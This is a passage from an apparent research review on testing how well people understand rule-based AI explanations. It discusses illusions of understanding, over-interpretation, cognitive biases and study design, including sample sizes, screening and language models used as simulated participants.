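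Average ratings were slightly higher after the eight questions than before them, so taking the test did not cause the drop. Among the crowdworkers, only seeing the results made a significant difference, and 67% lowered their rating at that stage. With a moderator present, writing an explanation also lowered ratings significantly, as Rozenblit and Keil had found. Those participants spent almost 11 minutes writing, compared with less than seven for the crowdworkers, so they may have been more likely to notice what they couldn't explain. Researchers can't count on a few questions to make people judge themselves more accurately, at least when those people work quickly and get no feedback.

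The confidence ratings for individual questions fit this account. The crowdworkers were more confident than the moderated group throughout the test, although their answers were further from the right ones on average (1.22 answer ranges, compared with 1.07).

The size of the drop probably overstates the illusion somewhat. Participants learned how many of eight requests they had predicted the same way as the AI. The averages, 2.85 with a moderator and 2.66 without, look like failing marks, although guessing would have produced fewer than two right answers. Some people may have lowered their ratings because their mark looked bad, without considering how hard the questions were. Chromik and colleagues found that crowdworkers with five right answers still tended to lower their ratings, whereas moderated participants with four did not. Telling participants both their own score and the score expected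 from guessing would show how much this affects their ratings.

### Ratings that fall without a test

Ratings can also fall simply because people give them twice. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023), people rated how well they understood six things, explained one of them, and rated all six again. Ratings fell for the thing they had explained and for the others. For example, trying to explain how a zipper works could lower people's ratings of how well they understood snow formation.

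In the second of three experiments, which had 327 participants, a control group copied out a description of a room instead of explaining anything. Their ratings also fell, by about half as much as in the groups that wrote explanations. Meyers and colleagues suggest that people who were asked the same question again may have assumed their first answer was too high, used the extra time to think, or changed their idea of what "understanding" means. To make the last of these less likely, the instructions told people from the start to consider whether they could explain the causal steps, but the ratings still fell.

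The drop in the control group was only about a tenth of a standard deviation, so repetition alone is unlikely to explain the result of Chromik and colleagues. Their crowdworkers also gave nearly the same rating three times in a row, before the writing task, after it, and after the test. The finding about unrelated topics is a bigger problem, because a person who does badly on a test about a bank's network may feel less knowledgeable in general. Her lower rating would then be weak evidence of what she had misunderstood in the network. To separate these effects, a study would need one group that takes a test on the rules, one that takes an equally hard test on something else, and one that only rates its understanding twice.

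### What carries over to rules

Feature scores can mislead people because they show how much each attribute counted for one borrower, but not that the effect of one attribute may depend on another. In the study by Chromik and colleagues, some people noticed such interactions but misjudged their importance, or drew general conclusions from a few unusual borrowers. Rules make some interactions explicit. For example, "If income is under 30,000 and debts are over 10,000, refuse" shows that large debts matter only when income is also low.

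A complete and accurate decision set with four rules should therefore create less of an illusion of understanding. It is more like a recipe than a zipper, because a reader can go through every step and knows when she has reached the end. This prediction comes from the psychology research, and none of these experiments tested it. A rule for a single decision leaves most of the system hidden, as feature scores do, and readers may overestimate how widely it applies. The insulin explanations, which were of this kind, raised perceived understanding but did not detectably improve participants' predictions.

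A study of group recommendations tested explanations that are closer to short, general rules. Waterschoot and Tintarev (2025), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?*, showed 271 people a system's restaurant recommendations for five friends, based on the friends' individual ratings. Each participant saw recommendations from only one of three methods. The additive method picked the restaurant with the highest total rating, "least misery" picked the one whose lowest rating was highest, and approval voting picked the one with the most ratings above 3. A third of the participants saw only the ratings and recommendations, a third also saw a sentence giving the reason, and a third saw that sentence with a chart.

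People rated their understanding after six practice cases and again after six test questions, and the second rating was lower on average. Waterschoot and Tintarev show this only in a chart, without giving the size of the drop or testing whether it was significant. They do not mention showing people their results, so the questions alone may have caused some doubt, unlike in the study of loan requests. Part of the drop may also come from rating twice, since no group did so without taking the test.

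The explanations did not significantly improve the test scores or the final ratings. People without explanations could often work out the method from the friends' ratings and the earlier choices, and the average test score across all groups was 72%. The choice of method did matter. People scored significantly higher with least misery than with approval voting, but they felt they understood the additive method significantly better than approval voting. Either measure would have given a designer reason to avoid approval voting, but the two might have led to different choices between the other methods.

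The ratings also covered less than the test did. One of the two statements, "I can predict how the model will behave", matches the forward simulation questions. But people also had to spot wrong recommendations, which they did 82% to 91% of the time, and judge which change would alter a recommendation, which they did only 52% to 54% of the time. Someone can correctly say she can predict the system and still be unable to tell an applicant what to change. Asking people to rate each ability separately could show where they misjudge themselves.

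### When people learn more and rate themselves lower

People may rate their understanding lower after an explanation even when they have learned from it, so a falling rating is not always a sign of an earlier illusion or a bad explanation. Before Ana asks the bank how it decides, she may think that it simply turns away people who miss payments, and rate her understanding at 4 out of 5. After reading all the rules, she knows about the income and debt thresholds, but also that the rules only imitate a network. She may now rate her understanding at 3, although she could answer more questions than before.

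In *Better Together?*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) use the term "calibrating understanding" for how people judge what they know against the information they have now, rather than against their earlier rating. They gave 43 people without technical training up to 36 short explanations of an Austrian system for predicting job-seekers' chances of employment. Twelve worked alone and the rest in groups. All rated their understanding from 1 to 5 after reading a newspaper-style article, and again after using the explanations and solving four tasks.

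On average, people's ratings of their own understanding hardly changed. Twelve people rated themselves higher at the end, 11 lower and 20 the same. Yet many said in interviews that their understanding had improved. One person who rated their understanding as good both times said that it was "much more informed now than the first superficial one". Changes in individual ratings were a poor guide to performance. Two people lowered their ratings by a point and got all four tasks right, while another went from 1 to 4 and got two right.

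These results make calibration plausible but don't prove that the people whose ratings fell had learned anything, because Schmude and colleagues gave the tasks only once, after the explanations. They cite clearer evidence from Cheng and colleagues (2019), who studied a system for student admissions. Explanations that showed how the system worked improved people's test results but could lower their perceived understanding. A later study found that similar explanations in finance raised perceived understanding, so fuller information does not reliably lower ratings.

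Designers who compare explanations by people's ratings may choose a shallow one because it never shows people what they are missing. A researcher can check for this by asking people, after they have read the rules, to rate how well they understood the system at the start. If Ana rated her understanding 4 before reading the rules and 3 afterwards, but now rates her original understanding 2, she thinks she has learned something. But people like to believe they have made progress, so she should also take one comprehension test before she reads the rules and another afterwards.

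## Reading more into a rule than it says

Someone can answer every question on an ordinary comprehension test correctly and still misunderstand the explanation. Most tests cover only what the explanation contains, but readers also draw conclusions that it does not support. To catch these errors, a test needs questions whose correct answer is "This cannot be told from the explanation."

### Three questions that Ana's letter leaves open

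Suppose the bank writes to Ana, "We refused your application because you have missed three payments. With one missed payment, we would have approved it." The letter is accurate. Ana earns 28,000 and owes 6,000, so she fits only the refusal rule about missed payments. Each of these questions goes beyond the letter:

- *Hugo earns 25,000, owes 20,000 and has missed one payment. Will the bank approve his loan?* People who turn Ana's letter into a rule for everyone will answer yes. But it describes what would have happened to someone with Ana's income and debts. The bank would in fact refuse Hugo, because his income is low and his debts are large.
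- *Did missing those payments make Ana less able to repay a new loan?* People who answer yes take a condition of the bank's decision for a cause in the world. Late fees may have left Ana worse off, or an illness may have caused the missed payments and be over by now.
- *Do an applicant's debts affect the bank's decisions?* People who assume that unmentioned factors don't matter will answer no. If Ana believes this, she may borrow another 9,000 before she applies again. The bank would then refuse her even if she had no missed payments.

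The right answers depend on what participants have read. If they had read the bank's whole decision set, they could answer the questions about Hugo and about debts. They still couldn't answer the question about repaying, because the rules describe decisions, not what happens to borrowers. If the rules only imitate a network, even the answer about Hugo is merely probable.

A test also needs questions that people can answer from the explanation. Otherwise, a participant could get full marks by choosing "cannot be told" every time.

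### Formats that people find easy

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) asked 200 people in the UK both kinds of question. The models predicted whether a patient had a high or low risk of a chronic disease. For 99 people the model was a decision tree, and for the other 101 it was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted attributes. Both models were simple enough to explain exactly, so people's mistakes could not come from inaccurate explanations.

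Everyone saw four types of explanation, each for a different patient and disease:

- The model itself appeared as a tree diagram or as an equation with its weights.
- A bar chart showed how important each attribute was to the model overall.
- A map showed how one patient's prediction would change with two attributes while the others stayed the same.
- A counterfactual sentence gave the smallest change that would reverse the prediction, for example a glucose level of 150 and a body-mass index of 29.

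For each explanation, people judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". One was about something the explanation stated, and the other was about something it left open. For the counterfactual, the second statement was that body-mass index and glucose were the most influential of all seven attributes. The counterfactual gives a change that would reverse the result, but doesn't rank the attributes.

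| Explanation | Right about stated information | Right about unstated information |
|---|---|---|
| Map of two attributes | 85% | about 24% |
| Importance chart | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

The figures marked "about" are estimates from the published regression coefficients. With three of the four explanations, people scored below 33% on unstated information, which is worse than choosing at random among the three answers. They chose "cannot infer" an average of 1.9 times out of eight, although it was the right answer four times. People who did well on stated information were not significantly better at recognising what was missing (*p* = 0.10).

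People also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The averages were 72 for stated information and 67 for unstated information. If they meant these figures as their percentage chance of being right, they were overconfident by about 8 points on stated information and about 40 on unstated information. On stated information, people who were right were more confident than people who were wrong. On unstated information, people who were wrong were more confident when they saw the importance chart or the model itself, and the other two explanations showed no significant difference. A loan officer who rechecks only the answers she feels unsure about would miss many errors about unstated information.

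Xuan and colleagues conclude that the explanations people understand best are also the ones they over-interpret most. But confusion could produce part of this pattern. Someone puzzled by an equation may choose "cannot infer" for both statements, which is wrong for the stated one and right for the unstated one. The least confident quarter of participants chose it only slightly more often than average. This counts against the objection, but it compares participants rather than explanations. Each explanation also had its own statements, so some of the differences between explanations may come from how hard the questions were.

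### How far this applies to rules

Of the four explanations, the tree diagram was the closest to a set of written rules, because each of its paths is an if-then rule. Only the 99 people in the decision-tree group saw it. They too did significantly better on stated than on unstated information. Across all four explanations, people who had the tree model recognised missing information less often than people who had the logistic regression. Xuan and colleagues suggest that people may read more into a model that looks simple, but the tree also used three attributes and the regression seven, which might explain the difference.

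The question about information the tree didn't state was whether blood pressure had the most impact on one patient's result. People tended to assume that the attribute at the top of a tree was the most important. This is unsafe because, for the loan policy, a tree that starts with missed payments and one that starts with income can give exactly the same decisions.

The marking of this question is debatable, though. Raising that patient's blood pressure to 130 would have changed the result, while raising the body-mass index to 38 would not have. Someone who took "impact" to mean the ability to change the result had some reason to answer "true".

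The risk of reading too much into a rule is probably greater when the rule covers a single decision than when people see a complete decision set, as with the illusion of explanatory depth. Testing this would require an experiment with written rules.

### Telling people where an explanation stops

In *Explanation Navigator*, three of the same researchers (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) later tried to prevent these errors with a chatbot. They first interviewed nine people about a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit-card limit. Seven assumed that the attributes in a counterfactual were the most important ones, and all nine assumed that a curve drawn for one applicant would also hold for others.

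Showing people three types of explanation side by side did not reliably help. Some people stuck to their favourite explanation and treated the others as confirmation of what they had wrongly concluded from it. The chatbot, called the Navigator, therefore tells people when the current explanation can't answer their question and why, then shows them one that can.

The experiment had 316 participants and six conditions. About half saw a chart of how much each attribute had raised or lowered one applicant's score. The rest saw curves of how that score would change if one attribute changed. Within each half, one group had only the explanation, one had a chatbot that explained its limits but offered nothing further, and one had the full Navigator. The chatbot groups had to ask at least five questions about each of two sample applicants.

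Everyone then answered five questions, without the chatbot, about each of two applicants they had not seen before:

1. Which two attributes had the biggest impact on the score?
2. Did a given attribute count for or against the applicant?
3. Would the score rise or fall if that attribute increased?
4. What single change would bring the score to 50?
5. Does a given finding hold for all applicants?

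Only four of the ten answers could be found in the explanation. For the other six, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation", and people chose it this often:

| Group | Chart | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that explains limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Full Navigator | 65.7% | 60.6% |

On the questions people could answer, accuracy with the chart rose from 67.6% without a chatbot to 80.4% with the Navigator, and accuracy with the curves rose by 13.4 points. This suggests that people had not simply learned to answer "cannot tell" to everything. People who had used the Navigator still gave an unsupported answer to more than a third of the open questions.

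The comparison with the explanation-only groups probably overstates how much the chatbots helped. People with a chatbot spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for those without one, and they practised asking the kind of question used in the test. The two chatbot groups spent similar amounts of time, so the Navigator's lead of 16 points with the chart and 26 with the curves is better evidence that showing a second explanation helps. People took the test immediately afterwards, and nobody knows whether the effect would last until a customer's next application.

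The ratings hardly reflected this. All three groups found the explanations about equally easy to understand. With the chart, people whose chatbot only explained the limits made fewer errors than people without a chatbot, but they rated the explanation as less detailed than the other two groups did. A designer who relied on that rating would have dropped a feature that reduced errors.

The bank could add a sentence to Ana's letter: "This applies only to your application, and we also consider income and debts." That would warn her about two of the three errors with almost no extra work. But neither the chart nor the curves were rules, and a fixed sentence is easier to skip than an answer to her own question, so the bank would have to test whether the warning works.

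### Misreadings of rules themselves

In the 2019 interviews by Jin and colleagues, some of the 32 laypeople thought the rules were instructions that humans had given the AI. One participant, who was considering a self-driving car, called a rule "very clear instructions to the AI". This would be correct if the bank's managers had written the loan policy. It is wrong if an algorithm extracted the rules from a network, because perhaps nobody chose the limit of 30,000, and the network does not use the rules to decide. Ana may ask the bank to justify the limit and find that no one can. A loan officer may expect the network to always follow a rule that it matches only 92% of the time.

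Some interviewees also mistook conditions for causes, though they were looking at feature attributions (how much each attribute counted in a prediction) rather than rules. One person saw that body weight counted for more than exercise in a diabetes prediction and decided to change their diet rather than go to the gym.

Another problem is that some people read "and" as "or". *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz, 2018) draws this point from research on the Linda problem. People read about Linda, a former student activist, and say which is more probable: that she is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. In one study 85% chose the second, which can't be more probable, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. When Hertwig and colleagues asked people to shade diagrams to show what they took "and" to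 mean, about a quarter included everyone who fitted either description.

People who make the same mistake would read "We refuse applicants with low incomes and large debts" as refusing everyone with a low income and everyone with large debts. They would expect Cara, who has large debts but not a low income, to be refused. They would also think each added condition makes the rule cover more people, when it actually makes it cover fewer. Forward simulation can detect this error if the test includes applicants who meet only one of the conditions. Wording the rule as "if income is under 30,000 and debts are over 10,000" may prevent the error, because "and" is clearer between whole statements.

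People can also read a rule backwards. Suppose the network refuses 300 of 1,000 applicants, including 141 of the 150 with low incomes and large debts. An applicant in that group has a 94% chance of refusal. But only 47% of the refused applicants belong to the group, so we can't tell from a refusal alone whether someone had a low income and large debts. Psychologists call mixing up these two probabilities confusion of the inverse. In an experiment by Villejoubert and Mandel, about half of the participants mostly gave estimates that matched the reversed probability.

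### Biases tested on rules and biases borrowed from psychology

Kliegr and colleagues review twenty biases and related habits of thought that might distort how people read rules. They apply findings from psychology to machine learning and call for experiments to check them. Fürnkranz and colleagues ran five crowdwork experiments in which people judged pairs of real rules, and these are relevant to at least four of the twenty. The table lists these four first, then five that Kliegr and colleagues infer from psychology.

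| Bias | What a reader of rules might do | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction fallacy | Find a result more likely because the rule has more conditions | Tested through rule length |
| Insensitivity to sample size | Prefer a precise rule based on few cases to a slightly less precise one based on many | Tested through precision and number of cases |
| Weak evidence effect | Believe a result less when a weak condition joins a strong one | Tested through the importance of conditions |
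| Recognition heuristic | Prefer rules with familiar terms | Tested indirectly, through how central a term is in a network of linked data |
| Confusion of the inverse | Swap the condition and the result | Inferred |
| Misunderstanding of "and" | Think that meeting one condition is enough | Inferred, mainly from the Linda problem |
| Reiteration effect | Believe a condition more because overlapping rules repeat it | Inferred |
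| Unit bias | Give every condition the same importance | Inferred |
| Confirmation bias | Pick out the rules that fit an existing opinion | Inferred |

Even the tested biases have weak support as causes of misunderstanding, because these experiments measured plausibility, not comprehension. The weak preference for longer rules in some subject areas fits both the conjunction fallacy and information bias, the tendency to value extra information that makes no difference. The weak evidence effect, by contrast, predicts that an extra condition can make a rule less convincing. With twenty biases to choose from, researchers can explain almost any result afterwards, so they should specify in advance which bias they expect and when.

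The review's most practical advice is to give numbers of cases instead of percentages, which has reduced errors of judgement in psychological experiments. The bank could write, "The network refused 141 of the 150 applicants with an income under 30,000 and debts over 10,000." If it added that the network refused 300 applicants in all, a careful reader could see that more than half of those refused did not fit this rule.

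## Participants, sample size and analysis

A researcher testing one of these biases, or comparing two forms of the loan policy, must decide whom to recruit, whose answers to keep, how many people to ask and how to analyse the results. Each decision affects whom the findings apply to or how small a difference the study can detect.

### Who takes part

Most participants are laypeople recruited online. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 220 papers with user studies from 2012 to mid-2022. In 152 of them (69%), the researchers tested only laypeople, and in 14 they tested only experts in the system's subject, such as doctors or lawyers.

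Crowdworkers usually earn a fixed sum per task, so they gain by finishing quickly. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) warns that they may interact with a system less, and more hastily, than real users would. A real applicant such as Ana, who needs the loan, may read her letter three times. But crowdworkers are often better educated than the average applicant. Baer and colleagues accepted only people with at least a bachelor's degree, and more than 60% of the people whose answers Lage and colleagues analysed had one.

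The students who compared decision sets with decision lists in 2016 were taking a data-mining course, so they had probably seen if-then rules before. Their 97% accuracy on the true-or-false questions is therefore weak evidence that loan applicants could read the same rules.

Loan officers know the subject, but they are scarce and busy. Suh and colleagues found several studies with only two or three experts. Experts' knowledge can also hide the effect of an explanation, because an officer who has seen hundreds of refusals may predict the network's decision about Cara without reading any rules. A control group is therefore especially important when the participants are experts.

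People affected by the decisions rarely take part. Only eight of the studies covered in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) included people with personal experience of the subject, mainly patients. The participants in the insulin experiments did not have diabetes and had to imagine having it.

A comparison between two forms of explanation may still carry over from one group to another, even if the scores don't. If crowdworkers find the right row of a table faster than the right line of a list, loan officers probably will too. Comparisons of reliance are less likely to carry over, because an officer who will have to answer for a bad loan has more reason than a crowdworker to doubt the network.

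Researchers can at least record who their participants were. Peters and Carman found no sign in 107 of the 152 papers about laypeople that researchers had asked participants about a technical background. Baer and colleagues did ask, and a third of their participants said they had one.

Peters and Carman also found that 150 of the 220 papers drew conclusions about "people" or "users" in general. They counted a paper if it had even one such sentence. They suggest using the past tense and naming the group, for example "participants preferred" instead of "people prefer". This makes the claim more accurate, but a designer still has to judge whether the finding applies to loan applicants.

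### Whom screening removes

Researchers rarely analyse everyone they recruit. Many use attention checks, which are simple questions that anyone who is reading will get right. Others use comprehension checks, which people can fail even when they are trying. In *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), a study of predictive policing, the researchers excluded people who failed attention checks. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, they mainly excluded incomplete answers and answers in English, because the study was in German. The shares vary widely:

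| Study | Recruited | Analysed | Excluded | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lage and colleagues | 900 | 367 | 59% | Errors in practice questions |
| Rawshan and colleagues | 640 | 340 | 47% | Failed comprehension check |
| *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* | 265 | 196 | 26% | Incomplete or English answers |
| *Even explanations will not help* | 209 | 180 | 14% | Failed attention checks |
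| Xuan and colleagues (Navigator) | 320 | 316 | 1% | Failed attention checks |

There is a good case for screening, because random answers hide real differences. If a third of participants click at random, a true difference of 12 points between two forms shrinks to 8, and the study needs more than twice as many people to detect it. Lage and colleagues wanted to remove the many people who were rushing through for the money, and they accepted that this might raise the accuracy figures.

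But a comprehension check also removes people who tried to read the rules and couldn't. In the experiment by Rawshan and colleagues, people given rules predicted the mushroom network correctly 78.7% of the time with the tree in view. If the check excluded the same share of every group, and the excluded people would have scored 50%, the rate for guessing, the average for everyone would have been about 65%. A bank that sends rules to all its applicants should expect accuracy closer to 65%.

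Screening can also hide the difference that a study is meant to detect. Suppose a researcher gives 100 people the loan policy as a table and another 100 people the policy as a list, then checks whether each person can read the form they received. Eighty pass with the table and 50 with the list. In both groups, those who pass go on to score 90%, and those who fail would have scored 50%. The two forms look equally good when the researcher compares only the people who passed, but the table would lead by 82% to 70% if everyone were included.

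Baer and colleagues avoided this problem by screening people before randomly assigning them to groups, so the check could not remove more people from one group than from another. Their results still apply only to people who can pass such a check. The best remedy is to let those who fail continue and report the results with and without them. If this costs too much, researchers could let a random tenth of those who fail continue, which would be enough for a rough estimate. Either way, they should report how many people each group lost.

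### How many people a comparison needs

The smaller the difference in scores between two forms of explanation, the more people a researcher needs to detect it. Statisticians usually express the difference as *d*, the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If the group shown tables averages 80%, the group shown lists averages 70%, and the standard deviation in each group is 20 points, *d* is 0.5.

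*Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the usual approximation for the number of people in each group:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold for significance. The 0.84 gives the study a power of 80%, which means that if the true difference is *d*, four out of five such studies will find a significant result. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the formula gives:

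| True difference | *d* | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 0.2 | 393 |
| 10 points | 0.5 | 63 |
| 16 points | 0.8 | 25 |
| 20 points | 1.0 | 16 |

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of people needed. The formula slightly underestimates this number for very small groups, so the numbers in the last two rows should be a little higher.

The insulin experiments had 15 people per group and could reliably detect only a difference of about one standard deviation or more, so they could easily have missed a useful improvement in predictions. Significant results from groups this small also tend to exaggerate the true effect, because a difference has to reach about 0.75 standard deviations to be significant. If the true difference is 0.5, every significant result in the right direction will overstate it by at least half.

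Many studies are this size or not much larger. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) covers 121 studies, which had between 3 and 680 participants each and 95 on average. Of these, 81 had fewer than 100 participants, often split among several groups. Peters and Carman found that 111 of 126 purely quantitative papers reported no power analysis, the calculation that links sample size to the difference a study can detect.

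The sample size from a power analysis depends on the effect size the researcher assumes. For the Navigator experiment, Xuan and colleagues assumed a "medium" effect and calculated that they needed 53 people in each of six groups. The policing researchers used the default setting of the same software and got 45 in each of four. Neither figure is based on how large a difference would matter. If the bank would change its letters for an improvement of 5 points, and the standard deviation is 20, the researcher needs about 250 people per group.

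Baer and colleagues did start from the scores they expected. They thought individual scores would lie between 35% and 95%, which implies a standard deviation of 17.3 points if all scores in that range are equally likely. With 50 people per group, they could then expect to detect a difference of 8.6 points. (They tested for a difference in one direction only, which lowers the 15.7 in the formula to about 12.4.)

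But with fully correct heatmaps, some people learned the pattern and others stayed near chance, so the standard deviation was 23.7 points. The comparison between fully correct and 85% correct heatmaps could reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more. The observed difference was 6.6 points, so Baer and colleagues rightly called the result inconclusive. Rule studies may face the same problem, because people who grasp the rules can answer almost every question, while the rest can only guess. A small pilot study would give a better estimate of the spread.

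With 1,000 people per group, a study can detect a difference as small as one-eighth of a standard deviation, or 2.5 points on the loan test. That difference would be statistically significant but would hardly justify redesigning a letter, so researchers should report the size of the difference and its margin of error as well as the *p*-value.

### Many answers from one person

Asking each person more questions does not replace recruiting more people. In the insulin experiments, 15 people per group each faced 30 test situations, which makes 450 answers per group. But someone who has misunderstood a threshold will get many of the 30 wrong for the same reason. If each person gives *m* answers, and a share *r* of the variation in answers comes from differences between people, the answers are worth only this many independent ones:

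effective number = total answers ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

If *r* is 0.2, the 450 answers carry about as much information as 66 independent answers. Treating all 450 as independent would make differences between groups look far more certain than they are.

The simplest solution is to calculate one score per person and compare those. A mixed-effects model keeps the individual answers and estimates how much people differ. In its basic form it is:

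answer = average for this form + this person's usual deviation + chance

The form of explanation is a fixed effect, because the researcher chose the forms and wants to compare them. The person is a random effect, because the participants stand for a larger population. Rawshan and colleagues used a model with both kinds of effect, which also adjusted for whether the explanation was in view and how many trials a person had already done.

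Lage and colleagues dealt with the same problem by subtracting each person's average response time from that person's times. This removes the difference between fast and slow readers, and it works because everyone in an experiment saw both short and long decision sets. If each person had seen only one length, the subtraction would also have removed the effect of length.

Test cases vary, just as participants do. If a test uses only eight loan applicants as cases, and three happen to resemble Ben, the result may depend on those three. Researchers can treat the case as a random effect alongside the participant, or give each participant a different selection of cases from a large pool.

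### The order of the tasks

Practice and tiredness can both affect people's later answers. In Rawshan and colleagues' experiment, sessions lasted 51 minutes on average, and all the forward trials came before the counterfactual ones. The forward trials prepared people for the counterfactual ones, but Rawshan and colleagues acknowledge that, because of this order, the experiment does not show how people would do on counterfactual questions without that practice.

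Lage and colleagues asked people a verification, a simulation and a counterfactual question in turn, and repeated this cycle several times, so practice and tiredness affected all three tasks about equally. They randomized the order of the decision sets.

A researcher can compare a list with a decision set in the same people by showing half of them the list first and half the set first, so that general improvement with practice cancels out. But people who read the set first may remember it and use it to answer questions about the list, while reading the list first may help less with the set. The researcher can prevent this by using a different policy for each form and swapping the policies between participants.

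### Many tests and a plan made in advance

At the 5% threshold, a comparison of two equally good forms will produce a significant result one time in 20. With *k* independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.95ᵏ

The chance of at least one false positive is 23% with five tests. With the 66 tests that Lage and colleagues ran, it would be 97%, so they used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. This lowered their threshold to *p* < 0.00076. The correction makes real effects harder to find. With five tests, the threshold falls to 0.01, and detecting a difference of 0.5 standard deviations takes about 94 people per group instead of 63.

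Researchers disagree about when to correct for multiple comparisons. Baer and colleagues made five planned comparisons without a correction, arguing that each answered a separate question. The choice made no difference, because all three significant reductions in accuracy would also have passed the corrected threshold of 0.01. Reporting exact *p*-values, as they did, lets readers check this.

A correction for multiple tests works only if readers know how many tests the researchers ran. Researchers can compare accuracy, speed, satisfaction and trust, try the analysis with and without slow participants, and report only the significant results. Registering the study in advance makes such selective reporting visible. Before collecting data, Baer and colleagues published their hypotheses, sample size, exclusion criteria and analysis plan. They also decided that a drop of 10 points, or two more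 errors in 20 questions, would be large enough to matter. Nobody met the exclusion criteria, so they analysed all 200 people. They labelled everything outside the plan as exploratory, including the comparison of ratings with scores.

The second insulin experiment would have benefited from a registered plan, because excluding one person changed whether rules had a significant effect on how often people followed the advice. If the exclusion criteria had been registered beforehand, readers could be sure that the result had not influenced the decision. A registered plan can still be flawed, however. Baer and colleagues registered theirs but underestimated the spread in their data.

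Readers also need enough detail to judge the analysis. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) recommends reporting how many people were in each group, how the researchers recruited and paid them, and exactly which statistical test they used.

### How many papers test explanations on people

All this takes time and money, which is one reason so few researchers do it. But Suh and colleagues' figure of 0.7% (128 of 18,254 papers) is almost certainly too low. They searched titles and abstracts for "human" or "user" closely followed by words such as "test", "evaluation" or "interview". They did not include "study", so the search could miss an abstract that mentioned only a "user study". Peters and Carman had already found 220 papers with user studies by mid-2022. Even if all 220 were among the 18,254, they would make up only 1.2% of them.

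Other counts are much higher. Suh and colleagues cite a survey by Nauta and others of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one in five tested explanations with users. The counts probably differ because they define explainable AI differently, since a broad search also picks up papers that only apply an existing method to new data. By either count, researchers publish most methods without testing them on people.

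Suh and colleagues read 237 relevant papers whose titles or abstracts contained search terms for human studies, but 109 (46%) had no human study of their method. Some researchers argued that their method was explainable by design and needed no test. Of the other 128 papers, 13 did not give the number of participants. In many of the 128, the researchers only asked people whether they found the method explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse alternative.

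### A computer model of the reader

Simulated participants would make testing much cheaper. One example is Rawshan and colleagues' computer model of users, a program that imitates how a person reads and remembers rules or weights. It stores each attribute, threshold and branch of a decision tree as a separate memory. The more often and the more recently the program has used a memory, the more likely it is to retrieve it. The program then chooses among the strategies that the 24 students had described, according to this formula:

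value of a strategy = chance of a right answer − cost of time × seconds needed

For the forward task, Rawshan and colleagues adjusted how easily the program forgets, how heavily time counts, and how much random error enters its reasoning for each participant. The program's average accuracy in 12 conditions then correlated at 0.91 with the participants' accuracy and was typically off by 1.8 percentage points. For the counterfactual task, the correlation was 0.72 and the typical error was 5.5 percentage points.

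Rawshan and colleagues fitted the program's settings to the same people's answers, so these figures show how well it can describe people who have already taken part, not how well it would predict the results of a new study. The correlations are also imprecise because there are only 12 conditions. Their 95% intervals are about 0.70 to 0.97 and 0.25 to 0.92. A stronger test would be to predict the scores for a new form, such as a decision table, before anyone has used it.

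For the forward task, the program fitted people's answers better than simpler models did, with one exception that involves rules. In the mushroom task, a plain decision tree with an allowance for random mistakes did slightly better on a measure that penalises extra settings. Rawshan and colleagues recommend the program for forming hypotheses and finding likely misreadings, but say researchers still need to test the results on people.

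### Language models as participants

Other researchers give the questions to language models. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, gave 14 models adapted versions of five earlier studies. They measured how closely the models' rankings of the explanations matched people's, using a rank correlation that is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. The correlation averaged 0.65 and ranged from 0.31 to 0.88 across models.

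Kenny and colleagues explain why a model can rank two forms of explanation correctly even when its scores are wrong. Suppose people score 80% with a decision set and 70% with a list, while a model scores 95% and 88%. The model's score is 15 points too high for the set and 18 too high for the list. Because these errors differ by only 3 points, less than the 10-point gap between people's scores, the model still ranks the set first. If people had scored only 2 points higher with the set, the same errors would have reversed the order. Language models are therefore least dependable for close comparisons, which also require the most participants.

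The average of 0.65 is less impressive than it looks, because three of the five studies compared only three conditions. Three items have six possible orders, so a random order is exactly right one time in six and has a positive correlation half the time. In one of these studies, the experiment on the legal alcohol limit, Kenny and colleagues replaced the alcohol data with invented data because the models probably knew the formula. Eight of the 14 models ranked counterfactual explanations first, causal ones second and no explanation last, as people had. But among the people, only the difference between first and last was significant, so a repeat with new participants might not give the same order.

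The study closest to testing rule-based explanations had 70 healthcare professionals improve a prediction model by editing its data. Some saw explanations of the data, some saw feature importance and decision rules, and some saw both. Those who saw both did best. The average correlation was 0.57, and two of the newer models, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Claude 4.8 Opus, scored −0.5.

Reliance is harder for language models to imitate. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) used an experiment in which 50 people saw the beginning of an AI system's answer and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. The questions covered five topics, and the answers varied in how certain they sounded. The best model's rates of reliance were off by 22.5 percentage points on average. Its estimates of the differences between topics were off by 8.3 points, whereas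 assuming that the topic made no difference would have given an error of 4.6. Two groups of 50 people would differ by about 3.5 points through chance alone.

Another model ranked the 15 combinations of subject and certainty much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.87, but its estimates of the differences between subjects were off by 19.6 points. A high rank correlation therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can estimate how much an explanation changes reliance. Wang and Hu tested only open models, which were much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so newer ones may do better.

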